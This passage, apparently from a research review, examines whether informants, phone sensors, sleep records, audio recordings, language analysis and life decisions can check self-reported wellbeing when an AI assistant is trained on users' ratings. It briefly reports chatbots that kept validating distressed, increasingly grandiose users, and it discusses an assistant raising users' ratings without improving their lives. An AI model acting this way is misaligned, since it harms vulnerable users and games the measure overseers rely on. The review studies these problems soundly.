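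That would make informants very valuable, but the evidence is thin. In the same model, people who rated themselves higher at the start tended, if anything, to rate themselves slightly lower at the end. This would be strange for ordinary scores, since in the survey of 4,999 people, life satisfaction correlated at .66 with life satisfaction six years later. The model adjusts separately for each person's usual level, so its coefficients are hard to interpret as simple predictions.

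The trial can't show whether informants notice a change in life satisfaction. Both groups exercised, one more intensely than the other, and the researchers combined them, so there is no inactive group for judging whether the programme made anyone more satisfied. The researchers also don't report how closely changes in participants' ratings correlated with changes in informants' ratings, which is the most important figure for checking one against the other.

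The trial's apparent disagreement between participants and informants about money management may not be real. Chrystal and colleagues report that participants' ratings of how well they managed their money fell by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while informants' ratings rose by 0.55. A fall that large would take participants' average from 0.85 to 0.30. But if the model used raw scores, as its description suggests, the 0.55 fall applies to someone whose starting scores were all zero. With the actual averages, participants' expected final score is about 0.86, almost unchanged. Chrystal and colleagues also warn that the money scale had low reliability.

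### Informants who expect improvement

Informants in an exercise trial presumably know that the person has been exercising, and something similar is true of PEACH. The trial's protocol, *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018), describes a plan for participants to tell one to three friends or relatives about their goal in the first week and keep them informed during the coaching. Participants also chose their own observers from among their friends, relatives and partners. The protocol doesn't specify how many of these observers were also people told about the goal, but some overlap seems likely. A friend who has heard for ten weeks how hard someone is working on being more outgoing may start to see a change, or may report one to be kind.

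In trials of psychological treatments for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the estimated benefit depended heavily on who rated the children. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2013) pooled randomised trials of dietary and psychological treatments and analysed them twice. They first used ratings from the people closest to the treatment, often parents who had taken part in it. By these ratings, every type of psychological treatment worked, with effects from 0.40 to 0.64. They then used the raters least likely to know which children had received the treatment. None of the psychological treatments now had a significant effect, and the estimate for behavioural treatments, such as parent training, fell from 0.40 to 0.02.

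Expectation may not explain the whole drop. The informed raters were often parents and the blinded ones often teachers, and a child can improve at home without improving at school. In *Reliability, validity, and change over time in disinhibited and disruptive behaviors*, a study of children with ADHD aged 5 to 12, parents' and teachers' ratings of change generally did not correlate. Still, readers should be cautious about an effect of 0.40 when the raters hoped to see one.

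A man will usually know that his wife talks to an assistant every evening, but the company can hide from him which version she uses. If it randomly assigns some users the version trained on wellbeing ratings and others an older one, informants in both groups should expect about the same improvement, so their expectations should largely cancel out when the groups are compared. This works less well if users can tell the versions apart and talk about them at home.

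### When other people notice first

Informants may be more useful when someone is getting worse but feels fine than they are for confirming an improvement. Mania, a state of abnormally high or irritable mood and increased energy, is a clear example. A man in a manic episode might sleep three hours a night, spend his savings and rate his life 10 out of 10. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, notes that people in such episodes often don't think they are ill. Its criteria for hypomania, the milder form, require that other people can observe the change.

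A reward based on this man's own ratings would count the episode as a success. His wife could correct that, but only if the company asked her the right questions. If it asked how often he seems cheerful, she would have to answer "very often", which would match his ratings. She would be more likely to report a problem if it asked about his sleep, his spending or whether she was worried about him.

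Families have described similar cases of people developing delusions while using chatbots. Summarising several press reports, Anderson and colleagues describe people who, over weeks, relied more on the chatbot, withdrew from others, lost sleep and became increasingly grandiose. In some cases spouses and friends called the emergency services, and the person was jailed or involuntarily hospitalised. Relatives who read the conversations said that users had come to treat ordinary supportive phrases as part of the evidence that the chatbot was confirming their beliefs.

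These signs are much easier to see than a moderate drop in anxiety, which may be why relatives noticed them within weeks, while observers in PEACH missed most changes for months. At least some users seem to have known something was wrong, since they told the chatbot that they were frightened, distressed or not sleeping, and it kept replying in the same enthusiastic tone. A plain weekly questionnaire might have caught those cases without a relative's help, but it would probably have missed a user who felt he was on the verge of a great discovery.

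Reporters usually hear about such cases because a relative noticed something and was willing to talk, often after a crisis, so they are unlikely to cover users who lived alone or whose families noticed nothing. They are also unlikely to hear about a relative who worried about late-night conversations and then decided that the user was fine. The reports therefore show that relatives sometimes notice serious harm, but not how often they miss it or raise false alarms. Relatives may also remember warning signs more clearly after a hospital admission than they saw them at the time. To estimate any of this, researchers would have to question the informants of many ordinary users regularly, before anyone knew which users would come to harm.

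## What sleep, activity and movement records show

Questioning the relatives of thousands of users every few months would be slow and expensive. A phone can record how much its owner moves and where they go every day without anyone answering a question. Researchers call this passive sensing, and they call a recorded behaviour a behavioural marker when they use it as a sign of wellbeing. Sleep length is a common marker. These records look promising as a cross-check because someone's mood when they answer a survey can't change the record of how far they walked days earlier. But nobody can tell from a step count alone how someone's life is going. Researchers have to work out what it indicates, usually by comparing it with self-reports.

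### From sensor to score

*Measuring Psychological Well-Being and Behaviors Using Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping* (Yi, Trudel-Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2025) describes the early steps in a pilot with 181 women from a long-running study of American nurses. To save battery, the pilot's app recorded the phone's movements in ten-second bursts and its location for 90 seconds every 15 minutes. Software then counted steps by detecting the rhythm of walking in the movement data. A second program estimated where the phone had been between location readings and calculated how long each woman had spent at home and how many places she had visited. Researchers call such summary measures features.

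Features calculated from phone data depend on assumptions. Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, assumed that people live wherever they spend most of the time between midnight and 6 a.m. This rule would misidentify the hospital as the home of a nurse who always works nights. They also asked participants for their addresses, which would correct such a mistake, but the extra information did not significantly improve their predictions of how people felt.

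The last step is to estimate wellbeing or illness from the features. Researchers typically collect features and questionnaire answers from the same people and train a model to predict the answers. The model might, for example, predict higher scores on a depression questionnaire for people who rarely leave home. It can then estimate a score for someone who has never filled in the questionnaire.

Training a model on self-reports makes its estimates of wellbeing less independent of those reports than they look. Suppose people who hate admitting to unhappiness also tend to go out a lot. The model will then treat going out as a sign of happiness, partly because of false answers. The problem is worse if a company keeps retraining the model on its current users. If the assistant has led them to rate their lives a point higher without changing how they live, the retrained model will add that point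 to its estimates. Training the model once, on people who have never used the assistant, would prevent this, although the model would still reproduce the ordinary errors of self-reports.

A company could also look at hours of sleep or kilometres travelled without using the model. Self-reports don't directly affect these numbers, but someone still has to decide whether a higher number means better wellbeing.

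### Pooled results for symptoms of illness

Most of the pooled evidence concerns symptoms of mental illness and compares people with each other. The preprint *Passive Smartphone Sensing of Adolescents’ Mental Health* combines 45 samples, totalling 2,939 people aged 12 to 24, and reports an overall correlation of .12 between phone data and mental health. The correlation was weaker among students than among other young people.

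Some markers track symptoms more closely. *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 19 studies with 2,930 participants. People who travelled further tended to have fewer symptoms of depression, with a correlation of −.25 that varied little between studies. Time spent at home had a weaker correlation with symptoms, at .10.

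In *The relation between passively collected data and PTSD*, Zhu, Sarawgi and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with 1,847 participants, nearly all of whom wore a device on the wrist or waist. Only 11 of the 18 features covered appeared in enough studies to pool, and two of those were associated with symptoms. People with more severe symptoms spent longer awake after first falling asleep, and their activity differed less between the busiest and quietest parts of the day. Neither association would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing 11 features.

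| Marker | Symptoms | People | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | Depression | 1,824 | −.25 (−.29 to −.21) |
| Number of places visited | Depression | 2,282 | −.11 (−.18 to −.03) |
| Time at home | Depression | 2,216 | .10 (.00 to .19) |
| Share of time spent moving | Depression | 748 | −.05 (−.21 to .11) |
| Time awake during the night | PTSD | 1,029 | .14 (.03 to .25) |
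| Difference between active and quiet hours | PTSD | 542 | −.10 (−.17 to −.03) |
| Total sleep time | PTSD | 1,120 | .02 (−.07 to .12) |

The correlations are weak partly because of errors in the questionnaires. Zou and colleagues estimate that a self-rating of life satisfaction correlates at about .60 with actual life satisfaction. If symptom questionnaires were equally accurate, and their errors were unrelated to errors in the phone data, a marker that correlated at .12 with the answers would correlate at .12 ÷ .60, or .20, with the symptoms themselves. Squaring .20 gives a valid variance of 4%. The same calculation gives about 17% for distance travelled. Zou and colleagues' figure for a single rating by a close relative was about a third. The comparison is rough because the phone figures concern illness and the relative's figure concerns wellbeing, but phone markers would have to be much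 better than these studies suggest to match a close relative's rating.

The depression figures may also be too high. None of the studies that Terhorst and colleagues pooled had registered its plans in advance, and only four were large enough to detect a correlation of .20 reliably. For nearly every marker they could test, small studies gave systematically different results from large ones, which often happens when researchers don't publish disappointing findings. Zhu, Sarawgi and colleagues found no such difference in the PTSD studies, but could test for it properly on only two markers.

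### Wellbeing in a German cohort

Someone without symptoms of depression can still be dissatisfied with life, so these results may not carry over to wellbeing. Zhu, Schoedel and colleagues (2026) studied wellbeing directly in *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults*. In July 2020, 553 adults answered the Warwick–Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale, which covers pleasant feelings, functioning (such as energy and clear thinking) and relationships over the past two weeks. An app on their Android phones had recorded ten features over the same fortnight, covering travel, walking, cycling, noise, light, screen use, and time in messaging and social media apps. This gave 7,635 days of data across all participants.

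The researchers suspected that two-week averages would hide a lot of day-to-day variation. Someone who is moderately active every day could have the same average as someone who alternates between long bike rides and days on the sofa. The researchers therefore used a statistical method that first sorted days into eight types, such as days with lots of movement and little phone use, and then sorted people into seven groups by how often they had each type of day.

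The groups did not differ significantly in overall wellbeing, pleasant feelings or relationships. They did differ in functioning (p = .04), but this is weak evidence because four outcomes were tested. The difference came entirely from one of the 21 pairs of groups. People who were physically active and used their phones little averaged 3.94 out of 5, while those who were often on the move and on social media averaged 3.61 (d = 0.47). The second group was also the youngest, at 35 on average, so age might explain some of the gap.

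Single features did little better. Overall wellbeing correlated at .10 with distance travelled and .08 with walking, neither significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation was −.21, with total screen time. Zhu, Schoedel and colleagues also tested whether certain lifestyles suit certain personalities, for instance whether extraverts benefit more from busy days, and found no evidence that they do.

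Distance travelled correlated less than half as strongly with wellbeing in Germany as it did with depression in the pooled studies. Pandemic restrictions may partly explain this, since they limited where people could go that summer. Illness may also be easier to see in movement data. Severe depression can keep someone at home for days, but among people who are mostly well, distance travelled may depend more on where they work. A company that used movement records to check an assistant might therefore detect some users becoming ill, but learn very little about whether the rest were more satisfied with their lives.

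### Changes in one person

All of these correlations compare different people, but a cross-check on an assistant requires evidence that the records and self-reports change together within the same person over time. Terhorst and colleagues found only three studies of location and depression with such evidence, and the studies' methods differed too much to pool the results. One found stronger correlations within people than between them, an encouraging result that needs to be replicated.

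Zhu, Yang and Thompson tested how much phone data add to what is already known about a person. They asked 179 adults around St. Louis to rate four pleasant and four unpleasant feelings from 1 to 7, five times a day for two weeks. Phones recorded location, screen use and calls. The researchers kept data from the 133 people who answered at least 40 of the 70 surveys. They trained several models on the earlier answers and tested them on each person's last four surveys, roughly the final day.

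The baseline simply predicted that each person would always feel the way they had felt on average so far. For unpleasant feelings, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, and it accounted for 40% of the variance in the answers. The best model, which used phone data as well as the person's earlier feelings, was off by 0.62 points. For pleasant feelings, the error fell only from 0.71 to 0.70, which could easily be chance. A model with phone data but no information about who the person was did far worse, with errors of 0.89 for unpleasant feelings and 0.87 for pleasant ones.

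The baseline's success is a reason to be cautious about impressive accuracy figures. It accounts for 40% of the variance in people's feelings but can't detect change, because it would make the same prediction on the day of a funeral as on any other day. Adding a fortnight of phone data hardly improved its accuracy.

Even the improvement of 0.04 is probably an overestimate. The researchers tried phone data from six time windows, with and without the participants' own addresses, and reported whichever version did best on the final test. They also didn't test their best model using earlier feelings without phone data. A model that used only earlier feelings did no better than the baseline, but it used a different algorithm, so some of the improvement may have come from the algorithm rather than the phone data.

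The standardised associations between each feature and changes in how a person felt over time were all below .06. People felt slightly better after spending time in a wider variety of places, and slightly worse at work.

A company with millions of users could detect small changes in markers this weak, because random error averages out in large groups, but it may not be able to tell whether wellbeing caused them. Suppose an assistant raises wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, and step counts correlate with wellbeing at .06. Steps should then rise by 0.2 × .06, or 0.012 standard deviations, which is about 50 steps a day if the standard deviation is 4,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the company would need about 109,000 users with the new assistant and as many without it. Even then, many other things could shift the average by 50 steps, including users sitting for a few extra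 minutes a day to chat with the assistant.

Becoming seriously ill may be easier to detect than a bad afternoon because it is a larger change. In *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression Severity*, Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues (2025) looked for studies that had followed people diagnosed with depression for at least 12 weeks, and found only nine. Six reported that sensor data could predict depressive episodes or the severity of symptoms, and four gave accuracies between 81% and 91%. Models fitted to individuals or using several kinds of data gave the best results. These accuracies also need to be compared with a baseline. If someone is depressed in 85% of weeks, a model that always predicts depression will be right 85% of the time.

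Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OAK-Mind*, tried to infer changes in depression without training on other people's questionnaires. They gave a language model a person's sensor data from two fortnights at least 50 days apart, along with the person's answers to two questions about depression at the earlier date. Separate copies of the model described how sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use had changed. Another copy combined the descriptions, and a last one estimated how the person would answer the two questions at the later date.

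The system correctly classified 56% of 124 people as improved, stable or worse using data from GLOBEM, a multi-year study of students at an American university. Always answering "stable" would have been right for 45%, and the best conventionally trained model was right for 47%. On a second student dataset, with only 40 test cases, the system was right for 52%, against 40% for always answering "stable". Its accuracy was lower for anxiety, at 45% against 42% in the first dataset and 48% against 35% in the second.

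These estimates still depend on self-reports, even without the training. The system starts from a self-report, relies on background knowledge from research that often used self-reports, and is judged by how well it predicts another self-report. The first answers could also account for much of its accuracy. Someone who reported no symptoms in March can't report fewer in May, so the only possible results are "stable" and "worse". Ji and colleagues compared their system with many others, but they all had the sensor data too. Testing a version with only the first answers would show how much the phone data contributed.

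### A longer night's sleep

A change in sleep can be hard to interpret even when the record is accurate. Suppose a user's watch shows that she slept six and a half hours a night in March and eight and a half in June. She may be catching up on sleep after leaving a job with early shifts, or she may be depressed and struggling to get out of bed.

Longer sleep can be a good or a bad sign. In *Sleep Compensation on Work-Free days Is Associated with Better Sleep Quality*, 67 people wore sleep trackers, and those who slept much longer on free days than on workdays reported waking less tired and sleeping better. But Amin and colleagues cite research in which longer sleep was associated with worsening depression in some patients. Whether the longer sleep or the worse symptoms came first varied between patients.

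If a group contains people of both kinds, the two patterns can cancel out and leave the correlation between sleep and wellbeing close to zero, even though sleep matters to everyone in the group. That could be one reason total sleep time correlated at only .02 with PTSD symptoms, though the two may also have little to do with each other.

More data might help with the woman in the example. If she is also going out more than she did in March, she is more likely to have recovered. But the simplest way to find out is to ask her how she feels, and then the company is relying on the self-report it was using the watch to check.

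### Measured sleep and reported sleep

A device can record how long someone sleeps, but not how satisfied they are with life, so researchers can compare self-reported sleep length directly with a device's record. People seem to know when they got up much better than how well they slept. *Light exposure and sleep architecture in real-world settings* compares changes within each person across 528 days of sleep diaries and Fitbit wristband data. The two records were very closely related for waking time (a standardised coefficient of .95), fairly closely for sleep length (.65), and hardly at all for sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep (.10).

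Agreement is lower when people describe their usual sleep instead of last night's. *Actigraphic estimates of sleep duration* covers 195 adults who all said they slept less than seven hours. According to actigraphy, which estimates sleep from wrist movements, only 54% did. Their reports were about half an hour too low on average and correlated with the measurements at .31. The correlation would probably be higher in a sample that included people who said they slept eight or nine hours.

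Self-reports also tend to be more extreme than measurements. *Age- and sex-related differences in sleep patterns* groups people by how much sleep they reported, from six to nine hours, and every group's measured average was between seven and eight. In *Sleep disturbances and disorders in the memory clinic*, a study of 526 patients, 73% of those who slept long hours by actigraphy reported short or normal sleep. Memory problems might explain some of the mismatch.

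*Comparing self reported and physiological sleep quality from consumer devices* cites research in which reported and measured sleep agreed particularly poorly in people with more severe depression, so the gap may be widest among the people a company would most want to check on. In *The effect of bright light therapy on sleep in pregnant women*, a trial with depressed women, 64 participants reported sleeping an average of 6 hours 50 minutes before treatment and taking 40 minutes to fall asleep. For the 35 with usable measurements, actigraphy gave 7 hours 39 minutes of sleep and 15 minutes to fall asleep.

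The women may still have been right about their sleep, because actigraphy infers sleep largely from a lack of movement and can count someone who is lying awake and worrying as asleep. For wellbeing, how bad a night felt may also matter more than whether it lasted over seven hours.

Some measurements also rely on self-reports. *Examining the impact of total sleep duration on daily affect* used participants' sleep diaries to decide which hours of wrist data to treat as time in bed. In Yi and colleagues' study, nurses carried phones that recorded their steps, but their sleep data came from a questionnaire each evening. A company would need to check how a device produces its sleep figures before treating them as separate from self-reports.

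Trials sometimes find that reported sleep improves while measured sleep does not, which is the kind of discrepancy a cross-check is meant to detect. In *A pilot randomized controlled trial of the ABCs of SLEEPING mHealth intervention*, parents of school-aged children with symptoms of insomnia used an app meant to improve the children's sleep. Reported sleep habits and insomnia improved, but actigraphy showed no effect on how efficiently the children slept or how quickly they fell asleep. The paper cites a review of nine trials with older children and adolescents that found the same discrepancy. As with the ADHD ratings, parents' expectations may explain some of the difference. But a child could also be calmer at bedtime without falling asleep any sooner, a real improvement that a wristband would not detect.

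### Missing data

Sensor records have a lot of gaps. In Yi and colleagues' pilot, the average day had 62% of the expected movement data and 58% of the expected location data, even though the volunteers had been answering the nurses' study's questionnaires for over three decades and research assistants were available to help them with the app. Zhu, Yang and Thompson had also planned to use Bluetooth connections, but dropped them because 103 of their 179 participants had no Bluetooth data.

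Researchers often fill gaps in sensor data with estimates. Zhu, Yang and Thompson predicted the missing values from the sensor data they had. Zhu, Schoedel and colleagues used a method that draws on whatever data each person has, which works if the gaps are unrelated to the missing values after accounting for the recorded data. They argued that most gaps came from malfunctions rather than participants' choices, but found that location data were more likely to be missing on days when people's other recorded behaviour was different.

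People may stop carrying or charging their devices when they feel bad, so their worst days may be missing from the data or recorded wrongly. Suppose a man spends his worst weekend of the year in bed, with his phone switched off in another room. The German study would have discarded both days, because it treated a day as invalid if every feature was zero or missing. A program that filled the gap from his usual habits might instead record two ordinary days, perhaps including a walk.

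It is hard to say how much missing data has distorted published results, because only six of the 18 published studies that Terhorst and colleagues checked described how they handled it, and three reported how much was missing for the main variables. The gaps themselves might be useful to a company, since a user who suddenly stops wearing a watch may need attention, though the cause may also be as minor as a lost charger.

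### New people and new places

A model trained on one group often fails on another. Ji and colleagues report that, in 2021, Müller and colleagues found that location data predicted depression much less well in a large, varied sample than in a smaller sample of students. According to *PULSE* (2026), the GLOBEM researchers later tested 18 algorithms on four datasets, and many of the results were close to chance when a model trained on one dataset was used to detect depression in another. *TimeSRL* (2026) describes such failures as a recurring finding.

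Newer methods haven't solved the problem. In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected phone and Fitbit data from 282 students at a Korean university in three yearly rounds, along with 53,139 reports of how they felt at the time. They trained models to tell high ratings from low ones on four scales, including stress and how pleasant people felt, and scored the models using AUROC. For stress, AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen high-stress moment a higher stress score than a randomly chosen low-stress moment. Guessing scores .50 and a perfect model scores 1.

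When the models predicted later feelings of the same students they had trained on, the average score was .598. It fell to .568 for new students in the same year, and to .542 when the models predicted a different year's data. The score for stress fell most, from .627 to .525. These figures are for the best of many models on each scale, including several designed to work on new groups.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the phones, questions and procedures also changed between rounds, so the lower score for a new year doesn't show that people's habits had shifted. Such differences would also be a problem for a company whose users have hundreds of kinds of phone and live in dozens of countries. Even though all of the Korean students attended the same university, the models did only slightly better than guessing from one year to the next.

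Fitting a model to each country or each user might help. *PULSE* cites research in which models of mood worked poorly across countries but much better when researchers adapted them to one country. But adapting a model to an individual requires that person's own ratings, which the assistant may already have influenced if they use it every day. Ideally, the company would collect several weeks of ratings and sensor data before a user's first conversation, but few new users are likely to agree to that.

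## What social contact, language and life decisions show

Records of social contact, language and major life decisions might reveal more about wellbeing than records of movement and sleep, because an evening with friends or quitting a job has an obvious connection to how someone's life is going, which a step count lacks. An assistant can influence some of these three kinds of record much more easily than others.

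### Sound recordings of daily life

Asking people how much time they spend with others only produces another self-report. To avoid this, some researchers have participants wear the Electronically Activated Recorder, a device that records 30 seconds of sound every few minutes. Research assistants listen to the clips and note whether the person was alone or talking, and what sort of conversation they were having.

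In 2010, Mehl and colleagues recorded 79 people in this way for four days, with a clip every 12.5 minutes. Both the participants and their friends rated the participants' wellbeing. According to the University of Arizona's *UA Psychologist 'Eavesdrops' on Happiness*, the happiest participants had about a third as much small talk as the unhappiest.

That finding did not replicate in a larger sample. In *“Eavesdropping on Happiness” Revisited*, Milek and colleagues (2018) pooled the original sample with three others (486 people in total) and found no reliable association between small talk and life satisfaction. They found more support for the other results. More satisfied people spent less time alone and more time in conversation, and had more substantive conversations.

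The correlation between life satisfaction and the share of substantive conversations was only .15, though Milek and colleagues call these associations moderate. It is slightly higher than the pooled correlation of .12 between phone data and young people's mental health. The Psychologist notes that two of the four groups were going through major life events, so the results may not apply to people in general. Satisfied people may also attract better conversation.

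### The amount of contact and its quality

In *Is Well-Being Associated With the Quantity and Quality of Social Interactions?*, Sun, Harris and Vazire (2020) separated the amount of social contact from its quality and looked at changes within each person. For a week, 256 American students wore the recorder and answered four surveys a day on whether they had been with other people in the previous hour, how deep the conversations were and how happy they had felt. At least six research assistants listened to each student's clips from the same hours and independently rated the contact.

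Students felt happier in hours when they had been with other people. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations based on the students' own reports of contact, and 0.45 based on the listeners' ratings. Most of the association remains when someone else records the contact, even though the listeners heard only about three minutes of each hour. The listeners' figure is equivalent to a standardised association of about .20. In Zhu, Yang and Thompson's phone study, the standardised associations with feelings were all below .06.

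The results for quality depended much more on who did the rating. Students who reported deeper conversations over the week also reported being happier (a standardised association of .37). Students whose conversations sounded deeper to the listeners were, if anything, less happy (−.24, with an interval from −.57 to .06). The students and listeners didn't agree about which students had the deeper conversations.

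One explanation is rater bias, where students who rate their moods favourably also rate their conversations favourably. But the listeners may also have been poor judges of how deep a conversation was. They were reliable about who spent more time with others, but they agreed so little about whose conversations were deeper that most of the differences in those ratings were noise. They did better with changes from hour to hour. Students felt happier in hours when listeners heard them reveal more about themselves (.14).

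Among the measures of quality, happiness was most strongly related to how much the students liked the people they were with. Sun and colleagues left out the listeners' ratings of liking because they thought a stranger with a few clips could add nothing to what the student reported. So the aspect of social contact that seems to matter most may be one that only the user can judge.

A call log records the phone number, time and length of each call, but almost nothing about the quality of the contact. A forty-minute quarrel between two sisters looks the same in the log as a friendly forty-minute chat. The log also leaves out contact in person, so it can misrepresent how much contact people have. A woman who moves in with her boyfriend will probably phone him much less, even though she sees him more.

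A phone's microphone could help a little without anyone listening to the words. In *Talking Less during Social Interactions Predicts Enjoyment*, Sandstrom, Tseng and colleagues (2016) used an app to collect data on 473 conversations that 36 people had. Participants enjoyed conversations more when they did a smaller share of the talking. This was a small pilot. Recording conversations this way also picks up people who never agreed to it.

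All of these studies have a gap that matters for checking an assistant. Sun and colleagues found that students feel better in company, but they followed them for only one week, which is too short to show whether someone who sees her friends more this spring than last is more satisfied with her life. Some students may also have sought company because they were already in a good mood.

### Predicting wellbeing from ordinary phone use

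*Everyday Smartphone Behaviors Predict Life Outcomes* covers 752 people chosen to resemble the German population. The researchers trained models to predict 42 life outcomes from phone records such as app use, notifications and typing, and compared them with models that used a personality questionnaire. The phone-based models did better for 10% of the outcomes and about equally well for half.

Personality predicted some outcomes, including wellbeing, better than the phone data did. The phone data were most useful for outcomes with visible signs, such as compulsive phone use, substance abuse and social and economic status.

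The comparison is somewhat unfair to the phone data because people rated both their personality and their wellbeing, so rater bias could strengthen the association between the two. A company also couldn't use the personality questionnaire instead, because personality changes too slowly to show an assistant's effects. The study therefore gives little reason to trust phone data for this purpose, but it doesn't provide a better alternative.

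*StudentSense* followed 151 students at the University of Melbourne through a 17-week semester. Students who used their screens more reported more loneliness on one of the questions about it. Those who spent more time at significant places, such as home or the university, were less depressed. Terhorst and colleagues pooled studies and found that people who spent more time at home had slightly more symptoms of depression. The two results may be compatible, because when a measure combines time at home and on campus, a student who attends every lecture can get the same score as one who stays home.

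Screen use is a flawed check on an assistant because chatting with it on a phone adds to screen time. A lonely user who found the conversations comforting could appear to be getting lonelier. Timing can also mislead. The Melbourne students' depression, anxiety, stress and loneliness all fell after their exams, so a company that released a new assistant at that time could easily credit it with the improvement.

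### Estimating wellbeing from words

Language looks more promising, since people talk about how their lives are going. The oldest method counts words from prepared lists, such as "happy" and "love" for positive emotion. A newer one converts a text into numbers that represent its meaning, then trains a model to predict the writer's questionnaire score from them. Researchers can also give a language model the text and a description of the scale and ask it for a score, without training it on any examples.

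Counting emotion words in everyday speech is a poor way to measure how people feel. *The Language of Well-Being* (2020) uses recordings from the same project as Sun and colleagues' study, and compares what 185 students said with how they reported feeling at about the same time. Their use of positive and negative emotion words had no significant association with their reported feelings. People can use such words whatever their mood, as when they say "happy birthday".

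People who listened to the recordings could partly tell how the students felt, so the recordings did contain information about feelings. The standardised association between the listeners' ratings and the students' own reports was .37 for positive emotion and .16 for negative emotion. Counting all the words also helped somewhat, since students tended to report more positive emotion when they spoke more than usual (.20). The paper cites a similar result from Kross and colleagues' study of Facebook posts by 311 people, in which word lists failed to track how the writers felt but human readers had some success.

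The researchers also grouped the words into 30 themes. After correction for the number of tests, only the maths theme was still significantly related to feelings. Students felt less positive emotion when they talked about maths. That may be useful to know about students, but talking about maths would be a poor sign of unhappiness in mathematicians.

Language models can use context that word lists ignore. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) tested 12 models on transcripts from 111 people in Scotland, who had each talked for a minute or two about a typical day in lockdown. The models estimated each person's score on a questionnaire covering topics such as purpose in life and relationships. The highest significant correlation between estimated and actual scores was .44. This is respectable for so little speech,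 and similar to the average agreement between self-ratings and informants' ratings.

The paper's summary gives a much higher correlation, up to .8 on 80% of the data. Loweimi and colleagues got this figure by leaving out the recordings for which the model's estimate was furthest from the person's real score. Removing the largest errors will raise almost any correlation. It also requires the real scores, so a company couldn't use it to find out which estimates for its users to trust.

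Another result, a correlation of .50 for one model, appears to come from only three people. The reported average, median, lowest and highest estimates fit a sample of three exactly, and so does the p-value of .667. Most of the models also gave scores that were far too low on average. One model averaged 54, while the people's real average was 92. This would make it risky to compare estimates from different models, or from one model before and after an update.

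Scores based on language agree much more closely with rating scales when researchers ask people to describe their wellbeing in their own words. Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022), in *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, found that scores computed from such answers predicted people's ratings almost as accurately as the scales' own measurement error allows. Nilsson, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *The Language-Based Assessment Model Library*, report that scores from prompted descriptions correlate above .80 with the matching rating scales and often predict relevant behaviour better than the scales do.

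Written answers are therefore a good way to collect self-reports, and possibly a better one than numerical ratings. But they are still self-reports. The two agree closely because the same person is answering the same question in both formats, so their agreement does not show that either answer is free of the assistant's influence.

Models that know only a person's circumstances make a different mistake. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested six current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on profiles of people who had answered the World Values Survey. Each model guessed the person's life satisfaction from 1 to 10. The guesses largely reproduced the differences between social and economic groups, but they varied much less than people's real answers. Guessing near the average for a given kind of person makes sense when a model is asked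 for the most likely answer, but it misses the well-paid, married user who is miserable. A model could make the same mistake with her chat if it relied more on her job and marriage than on what she wrote.

### Why chats with the assistant are a poor source

A company already has its users' conversations with the assistant, so estimating wellbeing from them would cost very little. Mitchell and colleagues favour this approach, but they warn that without proper validation, a model that scores text may measure something other than wellbeing, such as how expressive a person is, or only part of it, such as cheerfulness but not loneliness.

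Careful validation would reduce both problems, but the assistant would still influence what users write. Suppose one version of an assistant asks each evening, "What went well today?" and another asks, "How was your day?" People who use the first version will probably write more about good things, even if both groups had equally good days. Deleting the assistant's messages before scoring wouldn't solve this, because the users' messages are replies to them.

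The influence can also make a helpful assistant look harmful. A man who has never talked about his failing marriage might start to because he has come to trust the assistant. His messages would become gloomier just as he began to feel less alone with the problem.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that long use can gradually shift people's beliefs and goals, and that participants who know researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently. Both would affect the logged text as well as any questionnaire answers. Messages to friends would be a more independent source if the assistant hadn't helped write them. But reading them would be far more intrusive, and a cheerful message to a friend may be no more candid than a cheerful survey answer.

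### Decisions with real costs

If satisfaction ratings predict decisions such as leaving a job or a partner, those decisions offer a way to check whether the ratings reflect anything that matters to the people who give them. Choosing 8 instead of 7 on a survey takes no effort, but people who leave a job can lose their income, and people who leave a partner can lose their home and friends. A compliment might change someone's survey answer, but it is unlikely to make them withdraw their notice at work.

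Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, compared satisfaction ratings with later behaviour, using surveys that had followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for 20 years or more. Participants rated their satisfaction with their job, partner, home and health, and the researchers checked whether they changed jobs, separated, moved or went to hospital in the following year. In all three countries, people who gave lower ratings were more likely to do so, and the probability fell by a roughly similar amount with each extra point of satisfaction. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* reports, for example, that people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting.

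People were also more likely to leave after years in which they were less satisfied than usual for them, even after Kaiser and Oswald allowed for changes in income and family circumstances. Most phone markers lacked this kind of within-person evidence.

Kaiser and Oswald emphasise that a single rating usually predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education and number of children. It did so in nine of 12 comparisons, but mostly by tiny margins. For separations in Germany, the model with the rating accounted for 15.4% of the variance and the model with the other facts for 15.1%. Both models included age and each person's general tendency to leave, which may explain most of both figures.

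Some researchers conclude that people answer as though they had a reliable numerical scale for their feelings. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) cite this as an example of sensationalist talk about measurement in otherwise good science. The criticism seems fair, since ratings can predict behaviour without measuring feelings the way a ruler measures length. A cross-check needs only the more modest result that people who rate their jobs lower are more likely to leave them.

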